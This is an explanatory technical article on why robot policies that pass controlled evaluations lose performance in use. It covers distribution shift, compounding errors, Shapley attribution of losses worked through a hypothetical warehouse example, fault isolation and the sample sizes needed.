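# Why robots that pass controlled tests fail in use, and how the cause is traced

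## What a robot evaluation measures and what changes afterwards

A robot evaluation is a set of trials that developers run before they put a robot to work or publish a claim about it. They fix the task, the scene and the starting positions, or vary them on purpose. The result is usually a single number, the share of attempts that succeeded. The robot then works for months in a place where nobody controls the conditions. Engineers update its software, its lenses collect dirt, its moving parts wear, the goods and lighting around it change, and the people beside it change their habits. Any of these changes can lower performance, and because they overlap in time, it is often hard to tell afterwards which of them did.

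### Policies, episodes and success rates

A robot's policy is the program that turns its sensor readings into actions. For robot arms, the policy is now usually a neural network, and engineers most often train it by behaviour cloning. People steer the robot through a task by remote control hundreds or thousands of times, and training adjusts the network until its output matches what the person did in each recorded situation. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) restricts the term to models that generate the control commands themselves, which excludes language models that only choose from a set of ready-made skills. VLAs can handle far more tasks than older policies, but *Deployment-Time Reliability of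 Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists many factors that still disrupt them, including the shape and pose of objects, the lighting and the phrasing of the instruction.

The network is only part of what moves the robot. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) describes a typical arrangement at the Toyota Research Institute. Software resizes and crops the camera images and puts the sensor readings on a common scale. The network then outputs 20 numbers for each of the next 16 time steps, at ten steps a second. More software converts those numbers back into positions for two hands, and a controller turns the positions into joint motion. After eight steps, the network computes a new plan. The executable policy is this whole chain, so a change to the scaling or the controller can alter the robot's behaviour even when the network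 is unchanged.

An episode is one attempt at a task, ending in success, failure or a timeout. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot completed the task, but people can disagree about whether it did. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes three team members watching a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the empty cup over on the table. Two of them called it a failure and one called it a success. Of the 113 papers on robot hands surveyed in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), 98 stated a success criterion, and no two criteria were the same. Only 70 papers gave the number of trials behind a reported rate.

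Automatic scoring can record successes that the policy didn't cause. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) reports that 5 of the 200 scenes in one simulated test register a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy has done anything meaningful, so a policy that did nothing would score 2.5%.

### Running a controlled evaluation

A controlled evaluation is a test in which the task, scene, robot and starting conditions are fixed or vary only by design. In an unusually careful one, the TRI LBM Team grouped its real-world episodes into bundles. Each bundle had one starting arrangement and one episode per policy, in random order. The person at the robot did not know which policy was running, and an overlay on the live camera picture showed where to place each object. Each policy got 50 episodes per task and condition. Other staff re-scored about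 27% of the episodes, with a discrepancy of 2.31% in the success rate.

Many tests are small. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026) used 20 episodes per method, four for each of five variations, on three of its four industrial tasks. It counted an episode as a failure if the robot was stuck at one stage for 30 seconds. With so few episodes, chance can greatly affect the measured success rate. In *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), a robot assembled a gear in 25 of 30 attempts, or 83.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66.4% to 92.7%. When the success rate is near 50%, narrowing the interval to ten percentage points either side takes about 100 episodes.

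More episodes reduce the noise, but the measured success rate still applies only to the test conditions. The TRI LBM Team made their tasks hard enough to bring success rates near 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see, and they warn that changing the difficulty can raise or lower the absolute rate. They also tested under changed conditions, with new objects or on a different robot station, but avoided changes that would have made most episodes fail, since such episodes provide little information about which policy is better. This is sensible for comparing policies, but it means that a good score under their "distribution shift" condition doesn't guarantee good performance in the conditions of a customer's building.

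A shirt-folding test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues shows how much the mix of starting conditions affects a robot's success rate. The team ran one policy five times from each of five starting arrangements, and it succeeded in 72% of the episodes. It succeeded every time from three of the arrangements, but only 3 times in 10 from the other two. In a laundry where shirts mostly arrived in those two arrangements, the same robot would succeed around 30% of the time, even with nothing wrong with it. Later, after the laboratory was reorganised, the team ran the policy again from four of the old arrangements. It had originally succeeded in 13 of 20 episodes from those four, but this time it failed in all 8. If the true success rate were still 65%, the probability of eight failures in a row would be less than 1 in 4,000. Because the starting arrangements matched, the team could tell that something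 had changed, but they couldn't tell what it was.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse buys a robot arm to move items from a bin into cartons, and the arm passes its test with a 95% success rate. Three months later, the rate has fallen to 83%. Over those months, the vendor has installed a new version of the policy, the gripper's rubber pads have worn down, and a supplier has switched to new packaging.

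Statisticians describe such changes with a joint probability distribution, P(X, Y). X is the input, which here is whatever the cameras and other sensors record. Y is the right answer for that input, such as an item's category or the action that would pick it up. Distribution shift means that P(X, Y) in use differs from P(X, Y) in training or testing, and drift is distribution shift that builds up over time. The joint distribution factors in two ways, as P(X) P(Y | X) and as P(Y) P(X | Y), where the bar means "given". Each standard kind of shift changes one factor in one of these products while the other factor stays the same.

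In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. The new packaging causes this kind of shift if only its appearance differs. The camera records glossy film instead of brown cardboard, but the right place to grip is the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then run at night.

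In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. Suppose the share of soft bags in the bin triples before a holiday, but the bags look the same as before. If the arm is worse at picking bags than boxes, its success rate falls even though no item has become harder to pick. Hodge and colleagues also use the term for categories that appear for the first time.

In concept shift, P(X) stays the same but P(Y | X) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, a warehouse might start sending dented boxes to returns instead of shipping them. Worn gripper pads also cause concept shift if Y is the action that works, because the image is the same but the squeeze that used to hold the item now lets it slip. For robots that learn by trial and error, Hodge and colleagues report a related division between shifts that alter what the sensors record and shifts that alter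 how the world responds to an action, such as a change in tyre friction. Worn pads belong to the second group, and the wear may not be visible to a camera.

In practice, several of these changes can happen at once, and *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) allows for any combination of them. Glossy film may be slippery as well as shiny, so a single delivery can change both P(X) and P(Y | X).

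### Why small errors compound

Those definitions come from work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Mislabelling one photograph doesn't change which photograph a classifier gets next, but a robot's actions affect its next inputs, so those inputs can shift even when nothing else in the surroundings changes. If the arm grips a box off-centre, the next image contains a tilted box, and if the human demonstrators never tilted one, the training data don't show what to do. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, uses the misaligned grasp as its example of a shift that the policy itself causes.

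*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) calculates how many mistakes a policy trained on demonstrations may make when one mistake can lead to others. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step in the situations the demonstrator visited, and let an episode last T steps. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the policy would make Tε of them on average. But the first mistake can put the robot in a situation it has no training for, where it may get every remaining step wrong. The first mistake has a chance of at most ε of falling on any given step. It could fall on any of T steps and lead to up to T wrong steps, so the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. For a ten-second task at ten steps a second, with ε at 1 in 10,000, Tε is 0.01 and T²ε is 1.

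This is a worst case, though Ross and colleagues note that some problems do reach it. The bound falls to uTε if the policy keeps its error rate down to ε in the situations it reaches itself, not just in the demonstrator's, and if the demonstrator could recover from any of its mistakes at an extra cost of at most u. Their remedy, DAgger, aims for this lower bound. It runs the learned policy, has the demonstrator supply the right action for the situations the policy reached, adds these to the training data and trains the policy again. The new data cover the situations the policy reaches under the conditions at the time, but worn pads or slippery film can lead it into others.

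The theoretical results are worse for policies with continuous outputs, such as positions and forces. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems in which an early error can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, up to a ceiling. The growth factor in the proof is 17/16 per step, which multiplies an error by about 430 over 100 steps. Designers can partly protect against this by letting the robot carry out several actions before the network computes again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the usual reasoning, which is that errors have fewer chances to compound when the policy makes fewer decisions. However, the robot then acts on an outdated observation until the next computation.

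Compounding also makes the success rate very sensitive to small changes in the error rate per step. Suppose a pick takes 100 steps and a single wrong step ruins it. Success rates of 95% and 83% correspond to error rates per step of about 0.05% and 0.19%. A change too small to notice in any one movement can therefore account for the whole drop in the warehouse's success rate.

### Five sources of change

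Model updates replace the network or the code around it, and they take effect all at once. Even retraining on the same data produces a somewhat different policy, and the TRI LBM Team note that their confidence intervals don't include this variation. After their evaluation, they found a code error that had scaled some training data incorrectly. In a smaller simulated test, fixing the error made little difference under standard conditions but improved success under shifted ones.

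Sensor degradation changes the robot's input even when the scene stays the same. For example, a camera may begin to produce blurred images, or its mounting may loosen and vibrate. Software can cause a similar symptom. Hodge and colleagues mention a module that uses Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit.

Hardware wear changes how the robot carries out the policy's commands. Joints loosen, motors weaken and gripper pads lose friction, so the same command produces a different motion or a weaker hold.

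Environmental change covers lighting, weather, layout and the objects the robot handles. It can be gradual, like the seasons, or sudden, like a new supplier or a rearranged room.

User behaviour changes because people learn. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) criticises tests that replay recordings of people because they assume that human goals are fixed, whereas a person and a robot sharing a task adapt to each other. For example, warehouse staff who notice that a robot arm drops soft bags may quietly start picking those bags themselves. The arm's success rate will then rise while its grip gets worse.

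### Detection, attribution and explanation

Detection means establishing that something has gone wrong. For a single episode, Agia defines a detector as a program that takes the states and actions so far and returns either "ok" or "failure". Its quality depends on how many failures it catches, how few successful episodes it flags, and how early it flags a failure. Over months, detection can simply mean comparing 83% with 95% over enough picks to rule out chance.

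Attribution means assigning the failure, or the fall in the success rate, to the change or changes that caused it, and it is harder than detection. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) makes the same distinction between detecting a fault and identifying it, and calls detection the easier problem because it requires only that some fault is present. In a table of faults and symptoms in *A maturity framework for data driven maintenance* (2024), two faults produce the same pair of symptoms, so an engineer can detect either one but cannot tell them apart. The picking arm has this problem if worn pads and slippery film both make items slide out of a good grip. Symptoms can also appear far from their origin. Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, note that errors in a robot's perception software spread from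 one module to the next, and that the faults often depend on what the surroundings contain.

A natural test for a cause is to ask whether the failure would have happened without it. Ko (2026), in *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, uses a toy example to show how this test can mislead. A simulated robot drives at 1 metre per second towards a person 2 metres away. An internal signal registers the person and should trigger the brakes, but a suppressor blocks it. A separate drive restores the robot's speed whenever it slows. The robot comes within 0.3 metres of the person after 1.7 seconds, and the example is designed so that the suppressor is at fault. Yet if an investigator switches the suppressor off for the whole run, the robot still gets that close, after 3.3 seconds, because the drive now counteracts the brakes and holds the speed at 0.5 metres per second. The failure disappears only if the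 investigator also keeps the drive idle, as it was in the original run.

The warehouse could make the same mistake. If it fits new pads and the arm keeps dropping items because the film is slippery, the maintenance crew may wrongly rule out the pads as a cause. Ko can settle the question only because a simulator can replay the incident exactly with one thing changed, which a working warehouse cannot do. The example also concerns a single incident. The reason the arm dropped this box on Tuesday may not explain why its success rate fell by twelve points, or vice versa.

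Explanation means telling a person what happened in a form they can use. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) argues that details about a fault make it easier to act on, but that a repair works only if someone has correctly identified the underlying cause. If the arm's screen reads "item slipped", the message is true but doesn't show the technician whether the gripper pads or the film caused the slip. "Replace gripper pads" is much more useful, but if the film is the cause, the warehouse will replace the pads and boxes will keep dropping for another week.

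## Theory: when a fall in performance can be assigned to a cause

Dividing the hypothetical warehouse's twelve-point loss among the policy update, the worn gripper pads and the new packaging would be simple addition if each lowered performance by a fixed number of points regardless of the others. But suppose the updated policy lifts items faster. Either fresh pads or a slow lift would be enough to keep hold of a box, but worn pads may let it slip in a fast lift. Part of the loss then comes from the two changes together, and it isn't obvious how much of that part to assign to each.

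### Dividing the loss

*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that starts from the old system and replaces its mechanisms with the new ones, one after another, recording how each replacement changes the outcome. A mechanism is the way one variable depends on its direct causes, such as how often an item slips given the state of the pads and the film around the item. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to a drop in a trained model's performance.

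The answer depends on the order of replacement. The table gives invented figures for the warehouse under every combination of the three changes.

| Changes present | Success rate | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0 |
| Update | 93% | 2 |
| Worn pads | 92% | 3 |
| New packaging | 94% | 1 |
| Update and worn pads | 85% | 10 |
| Update and new packaging | 92% | 3 |
| Worn pads and new packaging | 91% | 4 |
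| All three | 83% | 12 |

The order of the three changes can affect which one looks like the main cause, even when the final state is the same. If the packaging changed first, then the pads, then the software, the warehouse would lose 1 point, then 3 more, then 8 more, and its managers would probably blame the software. If the software changed first, then the pads, then the packaging, the losses would be 2, 8 and 2 points, and the pads would look like the main cause.

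Zhang and colleagues remove the dependence on order by treating attribution as a cooperative game, the branch of mathematics that deals with dividing a joint payoff among the people who earned it. The players are the mechanisms that may have changed. A coalition C is any set of players, and its value, Val(C), is the change in performance when only its members take their new form and everything else stays as it was. For the warehouse, these values are the points lost in the table. Lloyd Shapley's formula of 1953 then gives each player d its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join:

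Attr(d) = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ Val(C ∪ {d}) − Val(C) ]

The sum runs over every coalition C that leaves out d, where n is the total number of players and |C| is the number of players in C. The fraction is the share of orderings of the players in which exactly the members of C come before d.

Three changes can be made in six orders. The update comes first in two of them and lowers performance by 2 points each time. It lowers performance by 7 points when it follows only the pads (10 − 3), by 2 when it follows only the packaging (3 − 1), and by 8 in each of the two orders where it comes last (12 − 4). The average fall is (2 + 2 + 7 + 2 + 8 + 8) / 6, or 4.83 points. The same calculation gives 5.83 points for the pads and 1.33 for the packaging, and the three shares add up to 12 apart from rounding.

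Splitting each interaction equally among the changes involved gives the same figures. The update alone lowers performance by 2 points and the pads alone by 3, but together they lower it by 10, so 5 points come from their interaction. The update and the pads each get 2.5 of these. One further point is lost only when all three changes are present, and each change gets a third of it. The update's share is therefore 2 + 2.5 + 0.33 points.

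The mathematical case for an even split rests on four conditions, listed by Budhathoki and colleagues, that only Shapley's formula satisfies together. The shares must add up to the total, a player that never makes a difference must get nothing, two players that make the same difference to every coalition must get the same share, and when two games are added together, each player's share must be the sum of its shares in the separate games. These conditions are reasonable for dividing money, but the physics of a dropped box does not determine that half of those five points should be assigned to the update. A different convention would give different shares from the same eight measurements.

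### Shares of blame and gains from repair

A manager who asks "what caused this?" often wants to know what to fix, and the Shapley shares don't show this. If the warehouse undoes only the update, the worn pads and new packaging remain, which together lower performance by 4 points, so it recovers 8. Fitting only new pads recovers 9, and going back only to the old packaging recovers 2. These gains add up to 19, more than the 12 points lost, because undoing the update and replacing the pads each remove the extra loss that the two caused together. Once the warehouse has fitted new pads, undoing the update recovers only 2 more points.

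Assigning each cause a share of the fall in performance is more useful for dividing a bill, for example between the vendor, the maintenance contractor and the supplier, than for choosing a repair. To choose a repair, the warehouse needs to know how much each one would improve performance and what it would cost. Here, a set of rubber pads would probably be the obvious purchase.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care using records from hospitals in the Midwestern United States, with some of the older patients removed, and tested it on hospitals in the South. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, worsened by 0.0366, and their method assigned 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the difference in patients' ages. They then added more older patients to the training data and retrained the model, which reduced the drop in performance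 by 36.6%. The two percentages need not match, because retraining on better data is a different operation from restoring the old mix of patients.

### Estimating combinations that never occurred

The warehouse has data for only two of the table's eight rows, the one with no changes and the one with all three. Zhang and colleagues estimate missing rows by importance weighting, which counts some old records more heavily than others so that the weighted records have the mix of conditions a given coalition would have produced.

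The warehouse can use its old picks to estimate the success rate if only the packaging had changed. Suppose 10% of items came in film before the switch and 70% did afterwards, and the arm, with its old software and fresh pads, picked up 95.2% of the cardboard boxes and 93.5% of the film-wrapped items. Each old film pick gets a weight of 70/10, or 7, and each old cardboard pick gets 30/90, or 1/3. The weighted success rate is 0.3 × 95.2% + 0.7 × 93.5%, or 94%. This fills in the "new packaging" row, even though the warehouse never ran the new packaging with the old software and fresh pads.

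Nobody can list and count the types of camera images, so Zhang and colleagues train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. If it was trained on equal numbers of both and gives a record an 87.5% chance of being new, the odds are 7 to 1, and the weight is again 7. When a variable has direct causes, they train one classifier on the variable and its causes and another on the causes alone, then divide the first classifier's odds by the second's. This removes any change in the variable that comes only from changes in its causes. The weight for a coalition of several mechanisms is the product of their individual weights.

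Weighting costs precision. With weights of 7 and 1/3, a thousand old picks give an estimate about as precise as 200 unweighted ones.

A policy update makes attribution much harder. Zhang and colleagues keep the model fixed while the data change, and they leave reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting, to future work. The update can still be a player in the game, because the Shapley formula needs only the values of the coalitions. But to estimate those values from old records, an engineer has to work out what different software would have done at every step. The standard estimator divides the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action by the probability that the old policy chose it, then multiplies these ratios over the whole episode.

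*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) notes that this estimator is correct on average but that its variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the mean squared error can grow as fast as 2 to the power of the number of steps in an episode. Even small differences between the versions at each step can make the estimate unreliable. If the average squared weight for one step is 1.05 and the steps are independent, the average squared weight for a 100-step episode is about 131, and a thousand recorded episodes carry roughly as much information as eight run with the new version. Many policies also output a single motion for each input, so the old and new versions may never choose exactly the same motion, which would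 leave no usable records. Engineers will usually have to run both versions to evaluate an updated policy.

### What the calculation takes for granted

In tests on synthetic data, Zhang and colleagues' method assigned the drops in accuracy to the mechanisms they had shifted. It was given the correct causal graph and 20,000 records from each environment. The method has demanding requirements: engineers must know the causal graph and have recorded every variable in it, the mechanisms must shift independently, and the old records must cover the new conditions.

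A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and no loops. Zhang and colleagues show why the graph matters with a model that predicts a quantity Y as φX, where φ is a fixed number. In one version of their example, Y causes X, so X is Y plus some noise. In the other, X causes Y. When the mean of the cause moves from μ₁ to μ₂, the model's average squared error rises by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both versions. With φ at 0.5 and the mean going from 0 to 2, the rise is 1. But the whole rise is due to the mechanism that generates Y in the first version and to the mechanism that generates X in the second.

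A robot could meet either case. X might be the reading of a load sensor in the gripper and Y the item's true weight, so that Y causes X. Or X might be the fill level someone sets on a packing machine and Y the resulting weight, so that X causes Y. Observational records cannot in general show which variable causes the other, but an experiment sometimes can, for instance if someone changes the fill level on purpose. Budhathoki and colleagues concede that when the data and background knowledge don't determine the causal graph, they don't determine the shares either.

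Researchers disagree somewhat about how much harm a wrong graph does. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the relation between X and Y, the correct graph assigned none of the loss to the distribution of X, while a graph with the arrow reversed divided the loss between both mechanisms. They consider the second answer less economical but possibly still meaningful. Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, are more critical of the 2021 method, which two of them helped develop. In their simulations of online sales, it failed when the graph had wrong or missing arrows. Shapley's formula makes the shares add up to the estimated total whatever graph is used, so they can look consistent even when the graph is wrong.

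*ShapShift* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only a division of the variables into two groups, which an engineer can supply more easily than a full graph. The answer is coarser, however, because the method cannot separate the effects of pad wear and film if both fall into the same group.

The need to record everything is also hard to meet. The warehouse probably logs the type of package, but few warehouses would log how slippery the film is or how thick the pads are. Without those measurements, slippery film and worn pads both appear in the records only as a lower chance of success for a given image and grip, so no formula can divide the loss between them.

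Importance weighting also fails when the old records contain no examples of a new condition. If no film-wrapped box arrived before the switch, the warehouse has no old film picks to count seven times. The method requires that anything that can happen under the new conditions also had some chance of happening under the old ones. Simultaneous changes badly violate this requirement and cause confounding, in which the effects of several causes are mixed together in the data. If the vendor updates every arm in the same month that all the pads wear out, no record shows the old software with worn pads or the new software with fresh ones. The warehouse's records show a loss of twelve points but none of the six intermediate values in the table, so many ways of dividing the loss among the causes fit the data equally well. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, but the warehouse could separate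 the effects of the software and the pads, for example by leaving some arms on the old version and fitting new pads to half of each group. Experimenters do much the same when they change a scene and a camera separately and then together.

The assumption of independent shifts is hard to meet even in a study designed around it. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, 2025) trained models to outline lesions in brain scans from 53 people with multiple sclerosis, using images from four centres and outlines by seven annotators. Switching annotators should have affected only the outlines, but the method attributed an average loss of 7.4% to the outlines and 1.6% to the images, on a score of how well two outlines overlap. When they switched imaging centres, it attributed 6.5% to the images and 2.6% to the outlines.

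The larger share went to the right mechanism both times. But the mechanism that should have stayed the same also got a share, and Gordaliza and colleagues suspect that the annotators had worked on different patients or had changed their habits over time. The reported spreads around the two main figures, 8.9 and 9.1 points, were larger than the figures, so a single comparison could easily point the wrong way. The true shares were unknown, and Gordaliza and colleagues recommend a check on synthetic data, where they are known.

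### How the five sources of change affect each other

Model updates, sensor degradation, hardware wear, environmental change and user behaviour are convenient headings for causes that can affect one another. The table lists the main causal links among them as they might arise in the warehouse, and the assumption each link violates.

| Causal link | How it works | Assumption in trouble |
|---|---|---|
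| Update → wear | A tighter grip or a faster lift wears the pads sooner | Independent shifts; also overlap, if worn pads only ever occur with the new version |
| Update → users | Staff relearn when the arm needs help | Independent shifts; also full records, since nobody logs what staff expect |
| Users → environment | Staff take soft bags out of the bin before the arm reaches them | Full records, if nobody logs the removals |
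| Environment → sensors and wear | Dust coats the lenses and abrades the pads | Full records, if nobody measures the dust |
| Wear and sensor faults → update | Recordings from worn robots enter the next round of training | A causal graph without loops |

Some of these links cause no error if the engineers include them in the graph. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025), which maps deployed machine-learning systems as causal graphs, distinguishes between a change that a variable inherits from its causes and a change in the variable's own mechanism. For example, an app's users may become more active because more of them are young, even though young and old users each behave as before. In the warehouse, suppose the update makes the robot squeeze harder, but the pads still lose as much rubber per squeeze at any given force as they did before. The pads then wear faster,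 but the mechanism of wear hasn't changed. Leaving the packaging aside, the update and the worn pads together lower performance by 10 points. The engineers would assign 4.5 of those points to the update if their graph had no arrow from the update to the pads, and all 10 if it had one.

Assigning the fall is more contentious if both mechanisms change, say because the warehouse also bought pads made of softer rubber. Zhou and colleagues argue that when one cause drives another, Shapley's formula averages over orders that are causally impossible. Their rule counts the upstream cause first. Suppose the update alone lowers performance by 2 points (including the effect of extra wear on the old rubber), the softer rubber alone lowers it by 3, and both together lower it by 10. Their rule then assigns 2 points to the update and 8 to the rubber, while Shapley's formula assigns 4.5 and 5.5.

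Their rule is probably no better for this case. It attributes the entire interaction to the rubber, although the warehouse could easily have bought the softer pads before the update arrived. The arrow shows which variable influences the other, but not the order in which people change the two mechanisms.

Some experimental evidence supports the link from updates to users. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) hired online workers to play a game in which an AI adviser judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and working out the answer without the adviser earned nothing. The adviser was right 80% of the time, so accepting all its advice also earned nothing on average, and players could profit only by learning when it was wrong. Halfway through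 the 150 rounds, the experimenters raised its accuracy to 85%. If the update introduced errors in cases where players had learned to trust the advice, the team did worse than with no update, because the players had to relearn when the adviser was wrong.

The game shows that a better model can produce a worse result through the people who use it. An engineer who compared the two versions on a bench, without those people, would record an improvement. The game involved no robot and had very little at stake, so it can't show how large the effect would be in a warehouse.

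The last row of the table needs different treatment because it contains a loop, in which an update affects wear, wear affects the recordings, and the recordings shape the next update. Engineers can remove the loop by treating each source in each month as a separate player, so that the March update affects April's wear and April's wear affects the May update. This greatly increases the number of coalitions, from 32 for five sources to 32,768 for five sources in each of three months.

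### Faults that produce the same readings

The game-theoretic methods compare many records from before and after a change. Model-based diagnosis, an older tradition, starts from one faulty machine and a description of how it should work. Its central concept for attribution is isolability. A fault is isolable if it can be distinguished from every other fault being considered, using the available readings.

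*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) starts from rules for how each component behaves when it works, and from the actual readings. A diagnosis is a set of components that accounts for the readings if those components are faulty and all the others work, and no smaller part of the set is enough to do so. Both this paper and *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) use the example of a circuit with three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders, A1 and A2. Each multiplier computes 3 × 2 and should output 6. A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and A2 adds those of M2 and M3, so both adders should output 12. A2 does, but A1 outputs 10.

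A fault in either M1 or A1 alone would explain the readings. So would a fault in M2 combined with one in M3 or A2. If M2 outputs 4 instead of 6, A1's result is right, but A2 can reach 12 only if M3 or A2 is also faulty. Suppose an engineer measures M2's output and finds 6. That rules out both pairs of faults but doesn't distinguish between M1 and A1, since M2 would output 6 in either case. Measuring M1's output would distinguish them, because it is 4 if M1 is faulty and 6 if A1 is. Reiter proves that, in general, a measurement adds no information if it contradicts none of the remaining diagnoses.

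Counting dropped boxes cannot show whether worn pads or slippery film is the cause, because both would increase the count. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) describes each fault by its signature, a pattern of ones and zeros that shows which tests respond to it. In the warehouse, two extra tests would give worn pads and slippery film different signatures. Staff could have the arm grip a standard test block every morning to detect worn pads, and drag a sample package across an unused pad to detect slippery film.

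| Fault | Items slip in use | Test block slips | Package slips on an unused pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn pads | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Slippery film | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Using only the test block, the warehouse can tell worn pads from slippery film as long as only one of them is present. If both are, the pattern is the same as for worn pads alone, and no one notices the film until the pads are replaced. Dragging the package across an unused pad reveals the film even when the pads are worn. According to the guide, engineers can generally isolate simultaneous faults only if the pattern they produce together differs from the pattern of any one fault alone.

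Engineers can't detect or isolate a fault unless some part of their model has more equations than unknown quantities. Extra tests and sensors work because they add this redundancy. *Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation* (2020) uses a model's equations to choose where sensors should go, but experimenters have to measure how much each sensor adds on a real robot.

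Whether a fault can be isolated can also depend on what the robot is doing. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) proves that some machines have states in which a fault's effect on the outputs overlaps with the effects of other faults, so that no fixed linear combination of the outputs and their rates of change can isolate it at that moment. In a simplified example, a gripper's controller commands a force of 20 newtons and the sensor reads 18. The motor may be delivering 10% too little force, or the sensor may be reading 2 newtons too low. If the command is zero, the weak motor gives a reading of 0 and the faulty sensor gives −2. An engineer may therefore be able to separate two faults by making the robot do something else.

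In a task with several stages, a failure may appear long after the error that caused it. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) tested AI agents that revise a robot's policy after it fails. In a tool-hanging task, agents that received feedback only once per episode kept revising the final reaching movement, although the mistake came earlier, and they achieved 7% success on new trials. When agents also received the outcome of each meaningful step, success rose to 90%. More data helped only where it covered the decision that had gone wrong. Feedback about individual motions was finer still, but it missed decisions that involved no motion, such as what the robot had recognised in an image.

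The 1987 theory has limits that matter for robots in use. Reiter prefers explanations with a single fault because components normally fail independently, an assumption that doesn't hold when an update wears out the pads. De Kleer and Williams exclude intermittent faults and anything that depends on the passage of time. Kuhn, de Kleer and Liu, in *Online Model-based Diagnosis for Multiple, Intermittent and Interaction Faults*, extend the approach to machines that move objects, such as printers and production lines, where several components can together affect the same object. This is closer to the warehouse, where boxes may fall even though the pads and the software are both within specification.

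### How many episodes it takes

None of these methods is worth starting until the warehouse knows that its success rate has really fallen. Suppose the true rate drops from 95% to 90%, and the warehouse wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of episodes needed in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

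where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The answer is about 430 episodes before the change and 430 after it. A test with 50 episodes in each period, a generous number for a robotics laboratory, would detect the same fall less than one time in five. The warehouse's actual fall of twelve points is easier to see and takes only about 100 episodes per period. The single point that the packaging costs on its own takes more than 8,000.

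Attribution requires much more data than detection. To show that the update and the worn pads do more harm together than their separate effects predict, the warehouse has to compare four combinations (neither, each alone, and both). With the figures in the first table, it needs nearly 1,000 episodes of each. To show that the pads' Shapley share of 5.83 exceeds the update's 4.83, it needs about 5,800 episodes of each, or about 23,000 picks in total. An analysis of a few hundred picks therefore gives almost no evidence about which share is larger.

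Noise can also lead a method to assign part of the fall to a change that had no effect. Budhathoki and colleagues recommend testing whether each mechanism has changed before assigning any of the fall to it, because two samples from an unchanged mechanism will almost always look slightly different. Zhou and colleagues found the 2021 method unreliable with about 30 observations, even when the graph was correct. A business comparing daily figures from one month with the next has about that many for each month.

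All these numbers hold only if episodes are independent, and in a warehouse they usually aren't. One pallet of badly wrapped boxes can cause a run of failures. If picks come in batches of 50 and outcomes within a batch have a correlation of 0.1, the number of episodes needed rises from 430 to about 2,500. A busy arm that makes 300 picks an hour can still collect that many in a day or so. A household robot that clears the table three times a day needs almost five months to collect even 430 independent episodes, and its parts and surroundings change during that time.

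## Controlled experiments that change the scene and the camera

A warehouse's records cover only the few combinations of changes that happened there. In a simulator, an experimenter can move only the camera and run the same policy thousands of times. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs this way. It started from LIBERO, 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects, for example putting a can of soup in a basket. The best model succeeded in over 97% of standard episodes.

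### Ten models under seven kinds of change

Fei and colleagues made seven kinds of change, one at a time. To change the viewpoint, they moved the camera that overlooks the scene to as much as twice its original distance, swung it around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it in place by 2 to 10 degrees. In other tests, they changed the arm's starting pose, reworded the instruction, altered the lighting, replaced the textures of walls and tabletops, blurred or fogged the images, or changed the layout by adding objects or moving the target.

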